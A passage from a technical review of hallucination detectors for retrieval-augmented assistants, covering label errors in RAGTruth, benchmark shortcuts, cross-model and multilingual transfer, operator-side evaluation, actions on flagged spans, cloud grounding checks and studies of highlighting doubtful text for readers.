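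| Interference from stored knowledge | 286 (8%) | The source names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", and the answer has "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 (10%) | |

The passenger count is a clear error that the annotators missed, but some readers would accept "a common route" as a fair paraphrase. The new labels therefore seem to reflect both corrected oversights and a stricter standard, and the counts don't show how many come from each.

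The test may also be circular, because a language model chose which answers the researchers reviewed, and RT4CHART, the detector they then tested on the new labels, also relies on a language model's judgements. But an earlier, separate relabelling, RAGTruth++, also found that the original labels missed many hallucinations. Two annotators independently re-marked 408 of the answers to questions and news articles, and the number of hallucinated spans rose from 86 to 865.

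### What missing labels do to a score

If a detector correctly flags "100 passengers", scoring against the original labels counts the flag as a false positive. Missing labels therefore make precision look too low. They also distort recall, because recall counts only labeled errors.

The table shows LettuceDetect's span scores, in percent, under three sets of labels. Kovács and Recski measured the scores in the first row with their larger model. Yu and colleagues measured the rest, possibly with the smaller model, so small differences between rows mean little.

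| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAGTruth | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 72.7 | 29.4 | 41.9 |
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | 91.2 | 13.5 | 23.5 |

LettuceDetect's precision is eight points higher on RAGTruth-Enhance than on the original labels, so about a fifth of the text that had counted as false alarms was unsupported. But its recall falls by almost half. The original labels had left out some unsupported text that LettuceDetect flagged and much more that it missed. One likely reason it missed so much is that it learned from the same annotators' work, including what they left unmarked.

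RT4CHART has no such training. It uses a language model to split an answer into separate claims, then checks each claim against overlapping chunks of the documents and again against the full text. On RAGTruth-Enhance, its answer-level F1 is 84.5%, compared with 68.1% for LettuceDetect and 72.4% for a commercial detector from Vectara. But 62% of the answers are now faulty, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 77%, higher than both LettuceDetect and the Vectara detector.

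RT4CHART's scores also depend on which model acts as the judge. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, recall rose to 99.2%, but precision fell to 66.3% and F1 to 79.5%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 93% of all answers, so an operator would learn little from its alarms.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, May 2026) measured annotators' accuracy as well as their agreement. It introduced TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers to questions about long documents. The documents average 9,300 characters, about seven times the length of the passages for RAGTruth's questions. Eighteen people labelled the answers sentence by sentence. After two rounds of training, single annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time.

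If the annotators' errors had been independent, two who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time on a yes-or-no label, and more often with the four labels available. The lower figure suggests that some sentences misled both annotators. Chen and colleagues therefore gathered up to six labels per sentence, removed the weakest annotators partway through and used majority votes. For sentences with three votes, agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

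A detector can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each annotator is right on 80% of yes-or-no labels and all errors are independent. Two annotators agree on 68% of the items, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. A detector that is right on 95% would match either annotator on 77%. It would match a majority vote of three annotators, which is right on about 90%, on 86%.

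The detector's score thus depends on the accuracy of the final labels, not on how often two annotators agreed. Label accuracy doesn't strictly limit the score, because a detector that has learned the annotators' habits can also match their mistakes. High agreement doesn't guarantee accurate labels. RAGTruth's annotators disagreed about 8% of the answers, but Yu and colleagues found a first error in 25%.

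### Longer documents

RAGTruth's questions come with at most 2,800 characters of passages, so scores on them don't measure how well a detector works on a long manual. Chen and colleagues tested six answer-level detectors on TRIVIA+, and all six did worse on documents over 5,000 characters. The F1 of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B fell from 0.73 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on those over 5,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024 prompted as a judge, fell only from 0.71 to 0.62. Part of the drop may be due to a different share of faulty answers among the long documents, because F1 depends on that share.

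On all of TRIVIA+, the prompted judge had the highest F1 of the six detectors, 0.69, without any labelled examples. In contrast, Niu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned detector clearly beat a prompted GPT-4. Chen and colleagues credit better models and a carefully written prompt. Their detectors give one verdict per answer, so the finding doesn't directly apply to marking spans.

### Code and tool output

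*Beyond Document Grounding*, from July 2026, tests detectors on code, on the output of developer tools such as test runs and file searches, and on structured documents. The code examples are based on programmers' fixes for real bug reports on GitHub, with errors injected into about half of them. The errors include invented function names, as well as changed values and conditions that stop the code from doing what the request asked. The test answers come from 12 software projects that don't appear in the training data.

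The team then reviewed all 2,038 code answers in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged doubtful labels, which were then judged again without reference to the first verdicts. The researchers settled disputes by checking the project's files from before the fix. They upheld 41 of 44 disputed errors, adjusted 235 span boundaries and removed 23 answers. The other new test sets had only automatic checks.

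The table gives results on the code answers in percent. The last two detectors trained on the benchmark's own training data.

| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Answer-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 11 | 37 | 17 | 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 14 | 50 | 21 | 69 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompted | 13 | 59 | 22 | 70 |
| LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base | 62 | 43 | 51 | 77 |
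| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 60 | 61 | 60 | 84 |

Flagging every answer would give an answer-level F1 of 67%, so the methods in the top three rows can barely tell faulty code from correct code. MiniCheck-7B, an answer-level checker, has 100% recall and 50% precision, exactly what flagging everything would produce. The new lines in a correct fix don't appear in any document, so checking them requires working out whether they follow from the request.

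The prompted judges do much better on ordinary prose than on tool output or code. With a general prompt, gpt-oss-120b has a span F1 of 67% on software project descriptions, 33% on tool output and 18% on code. An operator who tested it on help pages and then deployed it on a coding assistant would badly overestimate how well it detects hallucinations there.

### Injected errors and even odds

LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B's 60% score is strong evidence that training on the right material helps, but we can infer little from it about how well the model would detect mistakes that a coding assistant makes unprompted. The same language model altered the answers in the training and test sets, so a detector could score well partly by learning patterns specific to that model's edits.

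Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with HaluEval, an older collection in which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.996 there, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the errors arose naturally. Some of this gap comes from the share of false answers in each set. Half of HaluEval's answers are false, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. About 18% of the answers in the RAGTruth test were faulty, as calculated from the published scores, so flagging everything gives 0.30. But it is hard to explain by this difference alone why the model was almost perfect on HaluEval and made frequent errors on the other two sets.

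The code benchmark has a similar balance, with errors in 50.3% of its test answers. If LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B's answer-level precision and recall both equal its F1 of 84%, it would flag about one in six correct answers. If only 5% of a live assistant's answers were faulty, only about 21% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The team warns against reading the benchmark as a measure of how often real assistants hallucinate.

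### Shortcuts in the test data

A detector can also score well by learning a pattern in the test set that has little to do with unsupported text. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found such a shortcut in RAGTruth. Among Llama-2-7B's responses, 86% of the business descriptions contained a marked error, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the news summaries. The researchers wrote a rule that ignores the response's text and labels every business description faulty and everything else correct.

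The rule's AUROC was 0.71. ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's attention and layer activity, scored 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version, and SAPLMA, which classifies hidden states, scored 0.70. Within single tasks, where the rule is useless, ReDeEP scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON, which a simple classifier could recognise perfectly from the model's internal state. Detectors that use this state may therefore have learned partly to recognise JSON.

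Dubanowska and colleagues blame the way researchers pooled scores across tasks, not the corpus, since Niu and colleagues had reported each task separately. But even within a single task, a detector can score well by recognizing which model wrote an answer. On question answering, Niu and colleagues found errors in about 5% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-2-7B's. Ranking all the answers on this task only by which model wrote them gives an answer-level AUROC of 0.73. CORTEX's token-level AUROC of 0.937 on the same task is much higher than this shortcut would probably give, but the shortcut could account for much of a more modest score on answers from several models.

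Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Every AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55, which is about chance, and simple linear classifiers did no worse than the elaborate methods. This is a serious warning about detectors that use internal states, but the test changed the definition of an error as well as the material, because a language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. The study also didn't cover CORTEX, which appeared later, or detectors that read only the text, such as LettuceDetect.

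### Answers from a new model

Operators often replace their models, and a detector may not work as well on the new one. For example, the F1 score of Min and colleagues' detector for mathematics fell by 23 points when another model wrote the solutions. The problem is worse for detectors that use the assistant's internal states, because two models can organise the same kind of computation differently.

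*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B each have 32 layers of 32 heads. The researchers computed a known warning sign of hallucination for every head while both models processed the same unsupported token. The values for heads in the same position had a correlation of only 0.04. A classifier that learned to rely on a particular head in Llama would therefore rely on an unrelated one in Mistral.

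LEMON avoids this with a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. On RAGTruth's tasks, its mean token-level AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities and 0.51 for a classifier on hidden states. In another test, on ten models answering questions from memory, it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities.

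Some transfer is therefore possible without new labels, but 0.69 is a low score when few tokens are unsupported. RAGTruth lacks human labels for some of the six models. Qwen2.5-32B labeled those models' responses instead, so part of the score measures agreement with Qwen2.5-32B. LEMON needs the attention weights of the assistant's own model, so it can't be used with most closed assistants.

### Other languages

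A multilingual detector can lose accuracy when it is tested on labels from people instead of a model, as mmBERT did in Chinese when Rykov and colleagues moved it from PsiloQA to Mu-SHROOM. Many languages have no human-labelled test. Thoresen and Smart (2026) try to fill that gap with synthetic data in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers in 215 languages to include errors, and trained a small token classifier for each of 30 European languages. On held-out answers of the same kind, the F1 for unsupported tokens was 0.87 in Danish and 0.86 in German.

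Thoresen and Smart then ran the classifiers on real answers from five models. For the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, the classifiers flagged at least one token in 60% of the Icelandic answers and 7% of the English ones. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 19% and 3%. Small models probably do make more mistakes in Icelandic, but a classifier that raises more false alarms in Icelandic would produce the same pattern. Thoresen and Smart acknowledge this risk and add that tokenizers cut words in less common languages into more pieces, which gives a classifier more chances to flag something in the same sentence. The answers had no human labels, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the models' errors and how much from the classifiers'.

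### Testing a detector on an operator's own traffic

An operator cannot tell from any of these benchmarks how well a detector will work on a particular assistant, so the operator has to measure it. The first step is to store each answer with its question, the exact passages the model received, and the model's name and version. If an annotator sees a whole manual but the model received only three paragraphs, the annotator will judge the answer against evidence the model didn't have.

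A random sample is simple but inefficient when errors are rare. If 5% of answers are faulty, 400 random answers contain about 20 faulty ones. A detector that finds 14 of those 20 has a measured recall of 70%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Labelling only flagged answers is worse, because it measures precision but gives no information about what the detector missed.

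A better plan is to draw separate random samples of flagged and unflagged answers and weight each group's results by its share of the traffic. Here is an invented example with 10,000 answers.

| | Answers | Labelled | Faulty among those labelled | Estimated faulty in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 180 |

Precision is 50%, and the estimated recall is 500/680, or 74%. Without the scaling, recall would seem to be 100/104, or 96%. The estimate still depends heavily on only four misses, so the true number of faulty answers among the 9,000 unflagged ones could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 450, which puts recall between about 52% and 88%. Extra labelling should therefore go mainly to unflagged answers.

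**Blind double labelling.** Two people should independently label the whole of each answer without seeing the detector's flags, its scores or the name of the model. If they see the flags, they may accept them and skim the rest of the answer. Flagged and unflagged answers should appear in random order for the same reason. A third person can settle disagreements, or the operator can follow Chen and colleagues, who started with two labels per sentence and added two more only when the first two disagreed.

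Annotators need written rules before they start. In one example from Chen and colleagues' guidelines, an article mentions "Docter" and the answer calls him Pete Docter, Pixar's chief creative officer. The answer is true, but the guidelines require the label "not mentioned" because the article doesn't give his job. A film site might reasonably choose the opposite rule, which would change the detector's measured precision.

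Using a language model in place of the annotators is cheaper but can badly inflate test scores. Chen and colleagues had a commercial model label the TRIVIA+ test answers, and 75% of its labels were correct. A judge prompted with a few examples had an F1 of 0.93 against these labels but only 0.69 against the human labels. A model is more useful alongside annotators, flagging possible errors for them to confirm, provided it isn't also the detector being tested. RT4CHART, for example, could do this for about one US cent per answer with GPT-4o mini.

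The operator should report precision and recall for each task, model and language, along with the number of faulty answers each figure is based on. Dubanowska and colleagues advise comparing detectors with naive rules, so it is also worth calculating the scores from flagging everything, or from flagging every answer from the worst task or model. If the detector barely beats such a rule, its overall score mostly reflects the mix of traffic.

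An operator should use one part of the labelled sample to set the threshold and another to measure the result, because scoring the detector on the same answers used to choose the threshold will overstate its performance. Yu and colleagues recommend repeating such audits whenever the prompt, the search component or the model changes. For a detector, a new model is the most pressing reason to repeat them, since both the kinds of error and their frequency can change suddenly.

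## What can an assistant do with a flagged passage?

A flag has an effect only if software or a person acts on it. The table lists the possible actions, roughly in the order they would happen as an answer passes from the model to the user. Some need a detector that locates the unsupported text, while others need only one verdict on the whole answer.

| Action | When | What the detector has to supply |
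|---|---|---|
| Steer the model to another word | While the model writes | A score for each candidate token |
| Hold back a sentence | Before the sentence appears | A verdict on each sentence |
| Cut or rewrite a passage | After the draft is complete | The location of the passage |
| Choose another draft | After the draft is complete | An answer-level verdict |
| Send the answer to a reviewer | Before or after display | An answer-level verdict, though a location saves the reviewer time |
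| Mark the text | On display | The location of the passage |
| Log the answer | At any time | An answer-level verdict |

### Steering the next word

Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* (2026), an article that grew out of a master's thesis, describes software that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens just before a language model picks one. A detector checks the most likely candidates against the documents, and the software sharply lowers the scores of those that would be unsupported.

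The simplest detector in LettucePrevent is a fixed rule that rejects any number written in digits that doesn't appear in the documents. The table gives the results on 942 summary prompts from RAGTruth.

| Model | Unsupported numbers without the rule | With the rule | Reduction | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 23 | 66% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 | 22 | 86% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71 | 25 | 65% | 6% |

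These counts leave out numbers written as words, which some models fall back on. With those included, the reductions are between 52% and 65%.

The rule checks whether a number occurs in the source, not whether it is the right one. In the Hugging Face article's demonstration, the source gives revenue of 2400 million for 2021 and 3100 million for 2022, and the question asks about 2022. The rule would let the model answer 2400. It would also stop the model from stating the increase of 700 million, which is correct but does not appear in the source. The article therefore recommends the rule for extracting facts and not for arithmetic.

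LettucePrevent also has a trained detector for other kinds of error. It reads from left to right because an encoder such as LettuceDetect was trained on complete answers, but here would have to judge half-written ones. Both detectors are weak on half-written RAGTruth answers, with a token-level F1 of 0.39 for the new detector and 0.36 for the smaller LettuceDetect model.

With the trained detector switched on, unsupported spans in Llama 2's answers fell 27%, from 2,837 to 2,082, but the average time per answer rose from about 10 seconds to about 82. Qwen2.5 produced 4% fewer unsupported spans and Mistral 2% more, and neither change was statistically significant. LettuceDetect, rather than human annotators, counted the spans. It and the trained detector were both trained on RAGTruth's labels and may miss the same errors, so using one to steer a model could lower the other's count by more than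 it lowers the number of real errors. LettuceDetect also found more errors in Llama 2's answers than in Mistral's, the reverse of what RAGTruth's annotators found.

The article attributes the failure on Qwen2.5 and Mistral to their tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, because the detector was trained with Llama 3.1's. That explanation is doubtful, since Llama 2's tokenizer also differs from Llama 3.1's. Llama 2 was also the only model for which the detector checked every token. For the other two, the software skipped the check whenever the model's confidence in its first choice was above a threshold, 99% for Qwen2.5 and 80% for Mistral.

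To steer the model as it writes, a detector also has to judge words before the sentence is finished. In the ultrasound answer, "20 and 32" becomes wrong only when the later words "for the best pictures" are added. A detector could steer the model away from those later words instead, but RAGTruth's labels describe finished answers, so a detector trained on them doesn't learn when a sentence first goes wrong.

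*Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) combines steering with rewriting. It scores each candidate token as 0.6 times its similarity to the text accepted so far, measured on the model's hidden states, plus 0.4 times its probability, and drops candidates that score below 0.4. It then scores segments of accepted tokens, keeping those above 0.75 and discarding those below 0.55. For a segment in between, the model rewrites the lowest-scoring token and its two neighbours, up to three times. If the assembled answer still scores too low after another round, the system replies that it cannot answer.

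The token score doesn't compare a candidate directly with the documents. Any candidate with a similarity above 0.67 passes, however improbable it is, and a fluent error such as "20 and 32" is both probable and on topic. The next stage adds a comparison with the input, but it has a weight of only 0.2 in a segment's score.

Token-Guard's main results don't measure unsupported content. On RAGTruth, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 14.7% to 43.9%. This F1 is the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, so an answer with one wrong digit would still overlap almost completely. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Token-Guard reached only 15.7%, while prompting the model to reason step by step reached 32.7%. Token-Guard took 69 seconds per RAGTruth answer, compared with 11 seconds for step-by-step prompting.

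### Holding back a sentence

Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it. To stop an unsupported sentence from appearing, the software has to buffer each piece of text until the detector has checked it. The guardrails in Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service for running language models, do this by default, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. For Bedrock's agents, the default interval between checks is 50 characters (AWS, *StreamingConfigurations*). The marked phrase in the ultrasound answer is 58 characters long, so its first words could be on the screen before the model has written the last ones.

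Checking whole sentences avoids many such splits, and the delay can be short. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and its sentences average 25 tokens. Google Cloud says its grounding check takes under 500 milliseconds, so the first sentence would appear within about one second. If each check takes no longer than writing a sentence, the delay doesn't grow, because the model writes the next sentence during the check.

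A check of the complete answer can't start until the last word has been generated. An average RAGTruth answer has 131 words, or roughly 170 tokens, which would take 3.4 seconds to generate at the same speed. If the software displays the text during that time, the user may read it before the check finishes. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* warns that, with streaming, the service's check for relevance to the question may mark an answer as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it. The software can then retract or mark the text, but the user may already have copied it.

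A detector also has to keep up with the number of answers the assistant produces. Kovács and Recski report that LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 examples a second on one GPU, which is ample for one check per answer. But each check rereads the documents, so checking an answer after each of six sentences would reduce the rate to about 5 to 10 answers a second. Checking after each of 170 tokens would reduce it to one answer every three to six seconds.

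Detectors also limit the length of their input. LettuceDetect accepts 4,096 tokens, or roughly 16,000 characters of English, for the documents, question and answer together. AWS accepts 100,000 characters of source text but only 5,000 characters of answer, or about 800 words, so an assistant that writes long reports would have to submit them in parts.

### Cutting and rewriting

The software can delete a flagged span once the draft is complete. This works best on additions that stand alone. If a restaurant's record lists only takeout and the answer offers "takeout and delivery", cutting "and delivery" leaves a correct sentence. Other cuts ruin the sentence. In RAGTruth's answer about quartiles, the third quartile "splits the highest 75% of the data", and removing the marked words "highest 75%" leaves "splits the of the data". Cutting the marked phrase from the ultrasound sentence leaves "For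 3D ultrasounds, schedule the appointment", which is grammatical but useless.

Deleting a flagged passage can also make an answer more dangerous. Suppose a leaflet allows two tablets every four hours and no more than six a day, and the assistant writes "Take two tablets every four hours, but no more than eight a day." A good detector flags the second half. Deleting it leaves "Take two tablets every four hours", which would allow twelve a day. The leaflet supports every remaining word, so a second run of the detector would pass the sentence. Similarly, if the assistant reports the outbreak that affected 95 passengers and 5 crew as "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the software deletes the incorrect passenger count, the reader learns of only five cases.

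Rewriting a flagged passage can correct the number in a stated limit without removing the limit. Microsoft has a preview feature that returns corrected text along with the detection result. In the documentation's examples, it changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane and the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066.

A rewrite can still mislead. When the service corrects the interest rate from 5% to 4.5%, it leaves out the source's date, July 2024, so readers may not realize that the figure could be old. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft doesn't promise perfect results. Software should therefore check the rewritten text again, and an operator in a field such as medicine has good reason to withhold the whole answer instead.

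### Choosing another draft

Replacing the whole answer avoids leaving damaged sentences, and the detector doesn't have to locate the error. Niu and colleagues tested this on the 450 test inputs of RAGTruth with models from 2023. For each input, they took answers from two models with similar error rates and used their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B detector to choose between them. They used RAGTruth's human annotations, not the detector, to judge whether the chosen answer was faulty.

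| Models | Rule for choosing | Inputs answered | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Random | 450 | 52.4% |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Fewer detected spans | 450 | 41.1% |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | No detected spans | 328 | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Random | 450 | 9.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Fewer detected spans | 450 | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No detected spans | 448 | 4.8% |

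For the weaker pair, the drop from 52.4% to 19.3% overstates the benefit to users, because every draft had at least one detected span for 122 of the 450 inputs. Random choice gives 236 faulty answers and 214 sound ones. The strict rule gives 63 faulty answers, 265 sound ones, and no answer for those 122 inputs.

However, refusing those 122 inputs lost almost no sound answers. The looser rule, which answers every input with the less-flagged draft, gives about 185 faulty answers and 265 sound ones. Nearly all of the 122 additional answers were therefore faulty (the counts are approximate because the software broke ties at random). Many of these inputs were probably business descriptions, which both models got wrong about nine times in ten.

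With the stronger pair, the strict rule cut faulty answers from about 44 to about 22 and left only two inputs without an answer. The true error rates are probably higher in every row, because Yu and colleagues later found many errors in these test answers that the annotators had missed.

Niu and colleagues suggest generating more drafts so that more inputs have at least one acceptable draft. This helps when the model sometimes gets the answer right, but when the documents don't contain the answer and every draft is faulty, each extra draft is another chance for the detector to miss an error. If the detector misses 20% of faulty drafts, independently each time, the chance that it misses at least one is 36% with two drafts and 89% with ten. An operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and let the assistant decline after that.

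### Reviewers, marks and logs

An assistant can send an answer to a reviewer based on an answer-level verdict alone, but a highlighted span helps the reviewer see where to start. Reviewing answers before the user sees them suits drafted letters and reports better than live chat, where the user is waiting. To mark doubtful text for the user, the detector must always identify which passage to mark, and such marks may or may not improve readers' judgement.

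Logging leaves the answer unchanged, so a false flag doesn't affect the user. A log of the detector's verdicts can show that errors have become more frequent, and storing the flagged spans helps an engineer see what kind of errors they are. If most of the spans are opening hours, for example, the fault may lie in one field of the source records.

### What the cloud services return

An operator who buys a grounding check can take only the actions that its output allows. Microsoft, Amazon and Google return different things.

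| Service | Score | Location of the problem | Action the service can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Share of the text that is ungrounded | The ungrounded text | Return a corrected text (preview) |
| AWS | Grounding and relevance, each from 0 to 1 | None | Block the answer or only report |
| Google Cloud | Support, from 0 to 1 | Each sentence, with its citations | None, but software can filter by the score |

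Of the three, only Microsoft's check can point to part of a sentence, but Microsoft recommends its fast yes-or-no mode for live use and its slower, more detailed mode for development and debugging. The service is optimised only for English.

Amazon's check suits blocking, rerouting and logging. The operator sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99, and the service can block any answer that scores below it. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, the result contains the score, the threshold and the action, but no position in the text.

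The relevance score detects replies that don't answer the question, which grounding checks miss. If the user asks for the capital of Japan and the assistant replies that London is the capital of the UK, the reply is grounded but gets a low relevance score. Longer answers pass more easily, because AWS counts the whole answer as relevant if any one chunk is.

Amazon's service has two tiers that judge differently whether a source supports an answer. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard tier allows both. The same answer can therefore get different scores, and a threshold that works in one tier may not work in the other. If an operator on the Standard tier updates the settings without naming the tier, the service reverts to Classic, which could suddenly block more answers.

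Google's service is the best fit for holding back or citing sentences. According to Google Cloud's reference pages, it returns each sentence's start and end positions, its supporting sources, and a field showing whether the sentence needed checking. That last field matters because a sentence such as "I'm happy to help" has no source and doesn't need one.

### Tokens, sentences or claims?

Google's unit is the sentence, so software can hold back or delete one without leaving broken grammar, and annotators don't have to agree on where an unsupported phrase begins. But deleting "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" removes a correct name along with the wrong one. Deleting whole sentences doesn't protect conditions either. If the limit on tablets were in its own sentence, deleting that sentence would be just as dangerous.

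Checking separate claims is a compromise. A language model can split the sentence into "It starred Brad Pitt" and "It starred Kate Winslet", and the detector can reject only the first. The split requires another model call and may introduce errors. Software then has to match the rejected claim to words in the original sentence before it can mark or cut them.

Furumai and colleagues argue for scoring tokens because the right unit varies between tasks, and token scores can be combined into scores for larger units. They tested this on whole answers by giving each answer the highest score of any of its tokens. Across two collections and three open models, CORTEX's average precision has a mean of 0.75 with this method, compared with 0.74 for RAGLens, which learned from answer-level labels. CORTEX has a higher AUROC than all the answer-level methods in only two of the six comparisons.

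Token-level training therefore didn't clearly improve yes-or-no verdicts. An operator who only blocks, reroutes or logs answers has little reason to pay for labels on individual words. But CORTEX wasn't much worse at these verdicts, so an operator who needs locations for some actions can probably use one detector for everything. The experiment didn't test verdicts on sentences or claims.

Taking the highest token score works less well for long answers, because a single false alarm can flag the whole answer. If each supported token had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, a fully grounded answer of 170 tokens would have a 16% chance of at least one. Smoothing reduces the problem by lowering isolated high scores. With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, it raised CORTEX's answer-level average precision from 0.69 to 0.76. Furumai and colleagues smoothed less for whole answers than for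 tokens, setting the chance that neighbouring labels match to 0.930 instead of 0.993. An operator who wants both outputs can smooth the same raw scores twice with little extra computation.

Most assistants should score tokens but act on larger units. Token scores can guide a rewrite or a highlight. If the software removes text, it should remove at least a whole sentence and tell the user that something is missing, so that a lost condition doesn't go unnoticed.

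## Do readers judge answers better when doubtful passages are marked?

Accurate marks can help readers a lot when checking is easy, but poor marks help little and may do harm. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as comparing cars or correcting code, and many of the marks showed where a model was uncertain rather than where a document lacked support for the answer.

Marking doubtful passages works well if readers catch more errors, still use the correct text and don't spend much longer checking. An experiment that measures only how many errors readers catch can mislead, because a reader who rejects every answer catches every error.

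### Marks based on a model's uncertainty

The clearest benefit from marking doubtful passages appeared in an experiment on shopping. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 paid online participants to choose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. Participants looked up the figures with a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain answers. A second saw a measurement in red if GPT-3 had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green.

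All three groups did well on the first two tasks, where the tool was mostly right. On the third, the tool's first reply often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 26% of participants who saw no marks chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green. Each group had about 40 people, so the 32-point gain from red and green marks has a margin of error of about 20 points.

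The marks prompted participants to make follow-up queries. Among those whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with marks made a useful follow-up query on the third task, compared with 2 of 19 without marks. The marks caused little needless checking on the second task, where the answer was correct. There, 5 of 24 with marks made such a query, compared with 2 of 19 without.

However, the researchers had arranged for marks and errors to coincide. They gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so asking again usually produced the right figure. Even so, more than 40% of the participants who saw the marks chose the wrong car.

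In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that marking doubtful passages did not help readers judge answers better when the model's marks were used unaltered. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with answers by GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no marks. The other groups saw either improbable words shaded red, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or a single score for the whole answer. Participants could open the answer's links or search the web before deciding.

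Shading words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% without marks), but their accuracy did not improve (64.8%, compared with 65.7%). Agreement rose by about 6 points for correct answers and by 6 or 11 points for wrong ones, depending on which of the paper's two analyses one uses. Marks meant to convey doubt seem to have made wrong answers more persuasive, although one can't tell why from the study.

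Inaccurate marks may partly explain this result, since low probability detected hallucinations no better than chance in Furumai and colleagues' test on RAGTruth. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't measure how often their red words were wrong, so their result is evidence only against this kind of mark.

### Good marks compared with poor ones

The best evidence on how accurate marks need to be comes from programming. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers each corrected three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex, with ten minutes for each. One program had no marks, one had marks on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one had marks on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same program.

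Across the three programs, the two kinds of mark covered almost the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters), so the comparison tests where the marks were rather than how much text they covered. The first row of the table shows how often programmers working without marks changed the same tokens, which is a rough measure of the marks' quality.

| | No marks | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had changed |
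|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens changed when nothing was marked | 20.7% (all tokens) | 23.2% | 46.5% |
| The same tokens changed when marked | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Average time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed by the corrected program | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the marks, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers changed low-probability tokens hardly more often than the average token, and marking them made little difference. A better method marked tokens that needed changing more than twice as often as average, and programmers finished significantly faster with these marks than with marks on low-probability tokens. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

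The better marks helped even though programmers working without marks changed fewer than half of the tokens they covered. This is encouraging for detectors with imperfect precision, but edits don't correspond exactly to errors, and comparing two kinds of mark can't establish the minimum accuracy a detector needs. The better marks were also based on other people's corrections of the same text, which a working detector would not have.

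Some evidence also suggests that poor marks do harm. *HoT* (2025), a paper on highlighting the facts that an answer relies on, cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues. In that study, good highlights saved people time and effort when they classified texts, but poor ones made them less accurate.

Readers also seem unable to tell a misleading signal from a sound one. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned independently of whether the answer was right.

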